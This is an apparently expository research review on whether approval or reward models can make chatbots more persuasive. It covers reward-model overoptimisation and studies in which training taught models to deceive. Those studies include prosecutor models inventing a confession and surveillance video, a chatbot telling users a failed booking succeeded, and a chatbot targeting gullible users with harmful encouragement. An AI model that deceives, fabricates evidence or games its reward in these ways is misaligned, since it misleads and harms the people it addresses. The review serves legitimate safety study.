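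*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers recorded people's beliefs at several points in a conversation and compared the pattern with that of simulated listeners. Language models with ordinary role-playing prompts scored 64 for human likeness, while a human reference scored 80. A simulator that updated its beliefs by explicit probability rules scored 81. PersuArena's listeners have much more detailed instructions than an ordinary prompt, so they may be more realistic, but Liu and colleagues didn't check them against people. Researchers could use belief reports collected during real conversations to make that check, or to train a belief-change model on data showing which reply changed someone's beliefs.

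## Does a model trained on approval also work as a target for persuasion?

An approval model is probably a usable but weak target for persuasion. Several studies suggest that the replies people like and the replies that change their minds share some features. But nobody appears to have used a published approval model to choose persuasive replies and measured whether people's opinions moved further. The best available answer comes from related experiments and from calculating how much a score only loosely related to persuasion can increase it.

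### Why approval and persuasion come apart

A persuader wants to move someone from their present opinion towards a chosen one, but an approval score doesn't measure movement towards that opinion. If the woman who opposes the congestion charge asks a chatbot about it, a reply that agrees with her may well get the higher score, since raters in some datasets favour agreement, but it will leave her opinion unchanged or strengthen it. If a campaign for the charge let an approval model choose between arguments on both sides, it could end up sending her arguments against the charge.

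The campaign can easily avoid this by telling the chatbot to argue for the charge, so that every candidate reply takes the same side. The approval model then affects only how the chatbot makes the case. Because it rewards agreement, it tends to score replies higher when they concede more to her, which might win her trust or might undermine the argument. It also rewards clear explanation and a confident manner, which seem more likely to help. A persuader therefore needs to know whether, among replies that argue for the same position, the ones people like more also change their views more.

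Approval and persuasion probably overlap most when people already want to be persuaded. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, studied 301 young smokers who rated text messages meant to help them quit. The paper cites earlier research linking such ratings to later changes in beliefs, intentions and even smoking. But everyone in the study was trying to quit or planned to within a month, so the messages they found helpful served a goal they already had. A contented smoker might dislike the message most likely to worry him into stopping. The participants' ratings of a message's wording and of its visual design were also highly correlated, which suggests that they judged each message as a whole, so a high rating for helpfulness may partly reflect how much they liked the picture.

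### Approval training and wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers had a small language model, Llama 2 7B, answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained it by reinforcement learning against an approval model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They then gave readers three minutes with the passage and the model's argument to decide which answer was right, and paid them more if they chose correctly.

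Training raised the share of answers that readers accepted by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 46.7% of the original model's answers and 70.2% of the trained model's. These figures reflect belief as well as approval, since readers had to say what they thought was true and had money at stake.

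Wen and colleagues also trained a version against a reward model built from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this particular kind of task. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by a similar amount, from 41.0% to 65.1%. General votes on chatbot replies had therefore worked about as well as purpose-made data. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled readers far less often, so the effect wasn't an inevitable result of training. (A third experiment, on programming, rewarded code for passing two simple tests and so isn't evidence about approval models.)

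The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, and it sometimes invented nonsensical evidence. The trained model defended one answer throughout and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it produced a quotation full of economic statistics, and the reader cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

### Was the experiment fair?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model's input did not include the passage. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

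They then restored the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Training against the approval score raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended those details as realistic, arguing that many developers shorten their training texts and that people with little time can't check long documents.

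This criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches chatbots to mislead, but it weakens the evidence about persuasion less. When a model has no way to get the right answer and its reward model can't check the answer, the model can raise its score only by sounding convincing. A political campaign is in much the same position, because it has chosen its conclusion in advance. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the test with human readers, so the rise from 46.7% to 70.2% still stands as a measurement of what the original readers accepted.

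The task is still very different from political persuasion. Unlike someone who has opposed high immigration for twenty years, the readers had no prior opinion to defend and no reason, apart from the bonus, to care which answer was right.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers describe as the same size and different only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the March version moved opinions 3.50 points more. AISI points out that this difference is larger than the study's statistical model would predict from training a model with 100 times as much computation. Of the March version's claims, 76.2% were rated accurate, compared with 88.8% for the August version.

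Approval training may have made the March version more persuasive. OpenAI was using people's preferences in its post-training, and a chatbot that had learned to give fuller and more satisfying answers might also have become more convincing. But Hackenburg and colleagues call the developers' methods opaque, and other explanations fit just as well. The March version may have followed instructions better, which would make it more persuasive in an experiment that told it to persuade. It may also have learned to write longer replies with more claims in them. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update it withdrew doesn't settle the matter, because the March version dates from about four weeks before that update.

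After each conversation, participants also rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they had "learned a lot". The table compares three models with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It leaves out conversations that used the fact-giving prompt, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Extra belief shift (points) | Extra feeling of having learned (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
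|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.3 | +5.2 | −11.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −7.5 |
| Grok-3 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −16.3 |

The models whose users felt they had learned more were also more persuasive. Grok-3 made about ten more checkable claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o, yet it was hardly more persuasive and its users didn't feel noticeably better informed. In these three comparisons, users' ratings of how much they had learned, a measure fairly close to approval, tracked persuasion better than the number of claims did.

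However, three comparisons can easily agree by chance. Also, people who have just changed their minds may say they learned a lot because that is a respectable reason for changing them. In that case, persuasion would be causing the good ratings, and a model trained to get good ratings could get them in other ways without becoming more persuasive.

### Preference optimisation in the 2026 experiment

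*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on pairs of winning and losing texts makes a model more persuasive after it has learned from persuasive examples. The method, identity preference optimisation, makes the winning text more likely relative to the losing one without a separate reward model.

The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly to remove its remaining tendency to avoid writing persuasive text, then on a collection of persuasive arguments, and finally on preference pairs. They randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups. Each person read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and gave their opinion before and after each text.

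| Text | Average change in opinion (scale units) |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after persuasive examples | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference pairs | 0.185 |

The persuasive examples made a clear difference (p = 0.006). The preference pairs added almost nothing (p = 0.807), but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to +0.06 for the pairs' extra effect, and the upper end is not far below the 0.076 gained from the persuasive examples. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent.

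More importantly, the pairs recorded persuasion rather than approval. The researchers chose each winner because it had moved readers' opinions further than the loser in an earlier study by Anthropic. The pairs also came from the same collection as the persuasive examples, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from them. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on pairs doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive, even when the pairs measure persuasion. It doesn't show what training on approval pairs would do.

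The GPT-4 result is weak evidence against a strong overlap between what people approve of and what persuades them. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human preferences, and the model received a persuasive prompt and a profile of the reader, yet its text was no more persuasive than neutral text. Other studies have found commercial chatbots highly persuasive in conversation, so the format and choice of topics may explain much of the GPT-4 result.

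### How much could an approval score gain?

Even a weak relationship between approval and persuasion could be useful to someone who can generate many replies and keep the best. If scores and true effects both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the expected benefit of best-of-n selection is:

gain in belief shift = correlation × spread × expected maximum

- **Correlation** measures how closely the approval score tracks the true persuasive effect among the candidate replies.
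- **Spread** is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, in points of belief shift.
- **Expected maximum** is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 draws.

The candidate with the highest of 12 approval scores will score about 1.63 standard deviations above the average. Its persuasive effect will also be above average, by 1.63 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between approval and persuasive effect. If that correlation is 0.3 and persuasive effect has a standard deviation of 3 points, the gain is 0.3 × 3 × 1.63, or about 1.5 points.

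The table shows other cases for 12 candidates. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either of them for an approval model.

| Correlation | Gain if spread is 3 points | Gain if spread is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for a score that correlates better with persuasiveness. The expected maximum is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, so going from 12 candidates to 100 raises the gain by only about half. If the correlation were negative, choosing the highest-scoring reply would make the chatbot less persuasive.

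If an approval model and a belief-change model choose from the same candidates, the spread and the expected maximum in the formula are the same, so only the correlations differ. Hackenburg and colleagues' belief-change model added 2.32 points to the Llama models. An approval model with half its correlation should add about half as much, or 1.2 points.

Small advantages might also build up over a conversation. If gains added up over the seven turns of an average conversation in that study, each choice of reply needed to contribute only a third of a point. On the same assumption, an approval model with a correlation of 0.05 and a spread of 1 point per reply would gain about 0.6 points over seven turns. Real gains may total less, because a second good argument may repeat the first.

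### Why published correlations are too high

Putting a correlation from an existing study into the formula may overstate the gain. For example, Shen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.4 between belief shifts and the predictions of ordinary language models, and the shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With 12 candidates, the formula would give a gain of about 14 points, which is larger than the total effect of most chatbots in these experiments.

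Using these two numbers in the formula is a mistake because they mostly describe differences between people and topics. Someone with no firm view on water regulation may enjoy the conversation and move 20 points, while someone with a firm view on abortion may find it irritating and not move at all. Across these two people, approval and persuasion are strongly correlated. But a chatbot can only choose between different replies to the same person, on the same topic, at the same point in the conversation. The formula requires the correlation and the spread among those replies, and both could be far smaller.

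Using simulated rather than human listeners, Liu and colleagues found that the levels of the answers to three belief questions were closely correlated (0.85 to 0.95), but the changes from one turn to the next were much less so (0.14 to 0.56). Among the changes, feeling understood and feeling more open had one of the weaker correlations, at 0.19. With 12 candidates and a spread of 3 points, a correlation of 0.85 would give a gain of 4.2 points, and a correlation of 0.19 would give 0.9.

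Even the ratings from the GPT-4o comparison show only that, on average, people felt better informed by the more persuasive models. An approval model could reproduce that ranking of models perfectly and still fail to predict which of 12 replies from the same model would persuade a particular person most.

### When the candidates are too similar

If the true effects of a chatbot's 12 candidate responses have a standard deviation of half a point, even perfect selection would add only about 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this limit had affected their belief-change model with commercial chatbots, and it would also apply to an approval model.

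Extensive post-training may have made the commercial models' replies more alike. If developers had already trained these models heavily on approval, their candidate replies would also tend to have similar approval scores, and the differences between those scores would be mostly noise. A published approval model might therefore add least to the chatbots that most people use.

An operator could get more varied replies by asking for one that tells a story, another that cites evidence, and a third that answers the person's main objection. But an approval model would then have to compare different kinds of reply, and any general bias in its scores towards one kind would matter more. If it scored warm stories above dense evidence, it could pick the less persuasive option every time, since the prompt to give facts was the most persuasive one in the 2025 study.

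### The missing experiment

Private data may already contain part of the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded belief shifts for tens of thousands of conversations, along with participants' ratings and thumbs-up votes. They could score those conversations with several published approval models and test whether the scores predict belief shift among people who discussed the same issue with the same chatbot and started from similar opinions. This would take little effort, but it couldn't fully separate the effect of good replies from the effect of receptive participants, because each person saw only one reply at each turn.

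A randomised experiment could. The researchers would have one open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, argue for an assigned position and write 12 candidate replies at every turn. They would randomly assign each participant to one of five ways of choosing between them:

- a random candidate
- the candidate that a published approval model scores highest
- the candidate that the same approval model scores lowest
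- the candidate that the approval model scores highest when a note at the start of the conversation asks for the most convincing case for the position
- the candidate that a belief-change model scores highest.

Random choice is the baseline, and the belief-change model shows how much a target built for persuasion can gain from the same candidates. Testing the lowest-scoring replies would show whether persuasion falls as approval rises. The added note would test whether an operator can steer an approval model towards persuasion, much as Sharma and colleagues steered one towards truthful answers.

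The researchers would measure opinions before the conversation, after it, and a month later, and have the chatbot's claims fact-checked. They should use several approval models, since one model's scores may not be typical, and include people with firm views as well as people with none.

The experiment would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.5 points, judging by the confidence interval that Hackenburg and colleagues reported for their own reward model. For the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 points, it would need more than 90,000 per group. An ordinary-sized study could therefore show that approval models help persuaders substantially, or that they help only slightly at most, but it couldn't show that they don't help at all.

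## What happens when the score is pushed too hard?

When an operator optimises hard enough against a real reward model, the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It means that generating more candidates in best-of-n selection does not always produce a more persuasive reply, although the formula for best-of-n predicts that it should. A hard enough search finds text that the reward model scores too highly, and such text need not change anyone's mind.

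### How quality rises and then falls

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Then they optimised a chatbot against a small model's score and checked the results with the large model.

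True quality followed a different curve for each method. Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the original chatbot, and α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model:

best-of-n selection: true quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves and β sets how soon the improvement turns into decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

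With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (both invented values), the peak is at d = 2, where quality is measured in standard deviations above an average unselected reply.

| Candidates (n) | Distance (nats) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
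| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Twelve candidates already give 86% of the best possible result, but this depends on the reward model. With a β of 0.5, quality would peak at only 0.5, with about 6 candidates, so 12 would be slightly too many.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 0.45 and β is 0.15, quality peaks at 1.11 after the chatbot has moved about 55 nats. Quality is still 1.05 at 100 nats, but by 400 nats the gain is gone, and at 625 nats the chatbot is worse than before training. These distances aren't comparable with those in the table, because reinforcement learning moves a chatbot much further than selection for the same improvement. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak than selection.

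The small reward model's own score kept climbing throughout, so an operator who watched only that score would miss the peak.

Random error can't explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus independent, bell-curve noise, choosing a higher score always improves quality, but by less than the increase in score. When half of the variation in scores is noise, a 2-point gain in score brings a 1-point gain in quality. The estimates of persuasive gain from an approval score made this kind of assumption, so they leave out any decline.

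Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length keeps rewarding it after extra length stops improving the answers.

More data and larger reward models reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better quality at a given distance from the original model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Training on preference pairs without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits those methods.

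These experiments measured how far a small reward model's score drifts from a large one's. When an operator uses an approval model to persuade people, belief change could peak before approval does, and the operator would have to measure opinions to find out.

### Choosing among a few replies

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can also overoptimise the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. The candidate with the highest score is often one that the reward model overrates. The paper proves that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as the number of candidates, n, grows, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. If responses with higher approval tended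 to be less persuasive, selecting by approval could reduce persuasiveness from n = 2 onwards.

In some experiments, accuracy fell even when the reward model chose among fairly few answers. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to choose among 2 to 48 answers to exam questions, and accuracy dropped as the score rose sharply. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell. Both papers propose remedies, so the researchers had a reason to pick settings where the problem is visible.

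A broader test of selection was more encouraging. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. The results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on a separate benchmark. So a more accurate reward model generally makes better choices among 16 candidates, although some of the 113 might have done better with fewer.

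Exam questions are also a strict test, because a fluent wrong answer gets no credit. Someone using a chatbot to persuade people, who has told it which side to argue, would mostly be choosing between usable arguments. Despite its errors, the belief-change model made the Llama chatbots more persuasive by choosing among 12 replies.

Best-of-n selection is also limited because it can make a particular reply at most n times as likely as before. If a chatbot writes nonsense once in a million replies, choosing among 12 candidates produces it at most 12 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can turn a very rare reply into a common one.

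### Text that fools the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find bad replies that three leading open reward models scored highly. Each reward model had a different weakness. The last column shows how often human judges confirmed that the reward model had given the worse of two replies the higher score.

| Reward model | What it overrated | Confirmed by human judges |
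|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Replies that repeat the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long replies with nonsense in the middle | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Replies without punctuation | 79% |

The weaknesses hardly carried over from one model to another. The researchers found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, even though NVIDIA made both.

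None of this text would help a campaign. A chatbot won't change the mind of a woman who opposes a congestion charge by repeating her question back to her.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found unreadable strings of word fragments and symbols that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, scored at 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 26 points means that a person would almost certainly prefer the gibberish. A second Skywork model, built on Qwen, had the same weakness.

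Random gibberish scored −3.4, so the reward model doesn't give all nonsense a high score. The high-scoring strings are rare, and Zhang and colleagues needed an optimiser with no penalty for straying from ordinary language to find them. A chatbot choosing among a dozen fluent drafts would almost never come across one.

Ordinary training usually fails less dramatically. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a chatbot for three times the optimal length, human judges confirmed a failure in only 18–24% of cases. In a related test with simulated raters, many of the overtrained replies were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. An operator would spot gibberish at once, but could easily miss that fluent replies had stopped becoming more persuasive.

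Comparing two reward models can warn an operator that training has gone badly wrong, but it offers little help in choosing between ordinary replies. In the simulated tests, disagreement between the models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary replies (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation with the quality of deliberately misleading ones (−0.70).

### Heavy training with a downloaded score

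A downloaded reward model can be a poor training target even without extreme optimisation. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same chatbot against 17 reward models. Most of the reasonably accurate ones worked about equally well if they came from the same model lineage as the chatbot and had been trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, results dropped significantly, and some of the highest-ranked reward models barely improved the chatbot.

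The researchers advise developers to train their own reward model using a good model's recipe rather than download the finished model. They tested skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so the drop may be a different size for persuasion. The same mismatch did much less harm in best-of-n selection, so selection is again the easier way to use a downloaded reward model.

A result that a developer considers a failure can still be a success for an operator with narrower aims. Han and colleagues found that training Meta's chatbot heavily to earn hearts made it use the word "bye" about four times as often, but real users also gave it more hearts.

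The same could happen with persuasion. Training against an approval score can amplify tricks that exploit the reward model, such as repeating the prompt, along with flattery and false confidence, which may exploit weaknesses in people. Readers accepted more wrong answers after such training, which suggests that the risk to people isn't only theoretical. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't guarantee that a heavily trained chatbot will be harmless.

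### Retraining on fresh judgements

An operator can also repair the score by collecting judgements of the chatbot's latest replies, retraining the reward model and continuing. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds should add βd log k to true quality. In the reinforcement-learning example, four rounds would raise true quality by about 2.1 at 100 nats, to 1.05. Half of that gain would come from the second round and half from the third and fourth together. The calculation optimistically assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

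*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated raters. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round chatbot became worse than the original, while chatbots from later rounds stayed better than the original. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Retraining worked best when the researchers pooled the comparisons from every round and restarted from the original chatbot each time. A chatbot that had already overoptimised often failed to recover when they continued training it. An operator who notices the problem late may therefore have to discard both the trained chatbot and the old reward model.

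Targeted examples can help too. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their misleading replies to a reward model's training data, labelled as the worse choice. Chatbots could then train for two to three times as long before their quality suffered, and after two rounds the search no longer found successful examples. In the simulated tests, however, the best quality a chatbot reached improved only slightly.

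Retraining the reward model on more human votes can't correct a mistake that the raters share. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a chatbot and its reward model may end up with the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. For example, if raters keep favouring answers that sound confident, each new round of votes will teach the reward model to favour them too.

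Fresh approval votes would only make the score better at predicting what people like. To make it predict persuasion better, an operator would have to measure people's opinions before and after they read the chatbot's latest replies, and do so again in every round. An operator who could collect that data could train a model on belief change directly, and would need the downloaded approval model only as a starting point, if at all.

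## Does training for influence make models dishonest?

In simulated tests, training a language model to influence its audience usually makes it less honest, sometimes drastically. It is much less clear how much this would happen with human listeners, because nearly all the listeners in these experiments were language models.

### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

Lies are hard to count in most persuasion tests because the persuader can make any claim it likes, and somebody has to check each one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using criminal trials from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had already split the transcripts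 into separate items of evidence, such as a constable's account of what he found under a bed. If the prosecution mentions a witness, document or date that isn't in the case's list of evidence, the prosecution has made it up.

One language model plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. Another plays the juror and sees only a summary of the case and the prosecutor's arguments. The prosecutor argues three times, and after each argument the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is:

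reward = final probability of guilt − starting probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", but the reward didn't depend on whether it obeyed.

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,121 trials, and tested them on 100 other trials. The juror was a larger Qwen model that was either neutral and started at 50%, or stubborn, started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming evidence.

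Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. Training raised both figures to 0.86. Both trained prosecutors therefore left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average across 100 trials, so the real strength of the evidence can hardly have mattered any more. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed, in a room that one of the men unlocked. The trained Qwen3-4B relied mostly on this evidence in its first argument, which brought the juror to 45%. In its second argument, it added a handwritten confession and surveillance video, timed to the minute, from the pub where the men had met. Neither was on the list, and the court's records end decades before surveillance video existed.

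An audience that is harder to persuade seems to encourage more lying. After training, 73% of arguments to the neutral juror contained fabricated evidence, compared with nearly all of those to the stubborn one. A plausible reason is that true evidence often persuaded the neutral juror but rarely persuaded the stubborn one.

After training, both models also made up substantially more things on two tasks they hadn't trained on, and the number more than doubled for Qwen3-8B. In these tasks, from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), the model plays a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a tired patient.

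### Which tactics earned the reward?

Wei and colleagues had a language model check every argument for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they considered acceptable and 11 unfair. The unfair strategies either distort the facts, for example by misrepresenting real evidence, or coerce the listener, for example by impersonating an official. Training increased the number of different unfair strategies per trial by more than 25%.

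That figure depends on a debatable classification. "Belief coercion" includes telling the juror what verdict to reach, which human prosecutors do every day. The strategies classed as acceptable include using time pressure, exploiting existing biases and provoking guilt or fear, which many people would call manipulation. The count of fabricated claims is stronger evidence because it depends on what was in the list, not on a judgement about which strategies are fair.

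To find out which strategies earned the reward, the researchers analysed 8,800 sets of arguments made with various prompts. They calculated the correlation between each strategy and the juror's final belief after removing the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and prompt. Without this adjustment, a strategy could appear effective just because a prosecutor used it mostly in cases that were easy to win. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher belief in guilt.

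Logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point for judging what follows) were also associated with success. So the prosecutor could have earned more reward by arguing better. But the reward did not distinguish a good argument from a forged confession, and reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward and is easy to discover. For a 4-billion-parameter model, inventing a confession is presumably easier than finding a better argument in the same dozen facts.

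### Lying, or failing to notice?

Wei and colleagues call a model's false claim deception if the model recognised that it was false, and hallucination if it did not. To separate the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then showed each claim, along with the real evidence, to versions of the model from all three stages and asked whether it was a true fact about the case. Sometimes they asked directly, and sometimes they first replayed the trial up to the moment before the fabricated claim, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

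Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given set of these claims as false, and every version did worse when playing the prosecutor. The researchers conclude that some of the fabrication comes from the model failing to recognise that its claims are false, rather than from deliberate deception.

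The test can't show how many of the wrong answers come from a model losing track of the evidence. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to anything would get the same results as one that had lost track of the evidence. A prosecutor model that answers "true" in the middle of a trial may also be staying consistent with the case it has argued. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since teaching a model to recognise fabrications will help only if failing to recognise them is the problem.

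### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a milder kind of training on more commercial tasks. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles, and instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they would buy, vote for or like. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winners. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

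The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% means that the trained Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained version's, where equal quality would give 50%. The 188.6% is a relative increase from a low base. The table shows the share of messages with each kind of misconduct before and after training with text feedback.

| Misconduct | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
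|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +39.8% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

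Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases are small. The 188.6% rise is about 32 more posts in the 1,024 tested. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is about three more pitches in 1,024. That could easily be chance, since three runs of the same check on the untrained model found 18, 26 and 26. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so popularity and disinformation don't have to rise together.

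"Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. A check based on this definition would catch that error but miss false statements that contain no numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies. Again, the trained models became more popular, and populist language and misrepresentation rose. But disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Across both models and both training methods, 13 of 20 rates rose, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience.

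The study also tested the pitches on people, which is rare in this field. Participants saw 49 pairs of pitches, each with one from Llama before training and one from after. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated shoppers. The result is statistically significant by the study's calculation, but that calculation treats the choices as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because only 38 people made all the choices.

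This check supports the claim that training on simulated customers can produce text that appeals to real ones, but it provides little evidence about whether dishonesty made the text appealing. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so people must have preferred most of them for other reasons.

### Training on users' approval

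An older experiment is closer to approval models because it rewarded the model for satisfying simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had used the same kind of rating from real users.

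Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users their flight was booked. It also learned to agree strongly with any political view and to encourage users tempted by drugs or violence. Some of this was bound to happen, since the researchers had set up users who rewarded it. They chose these situations because they expected harmful behaviour in them, and they describe one as unrealistic.

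In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints, as long as some detail distinguished users who rewarded bad advice from those who didn't.

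Standard tests would probably miss a chatbot like this. Even when every user in training rewarded bad behaviour, the models often scored no worse than before on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users did so, the models scored no differently from the original model.

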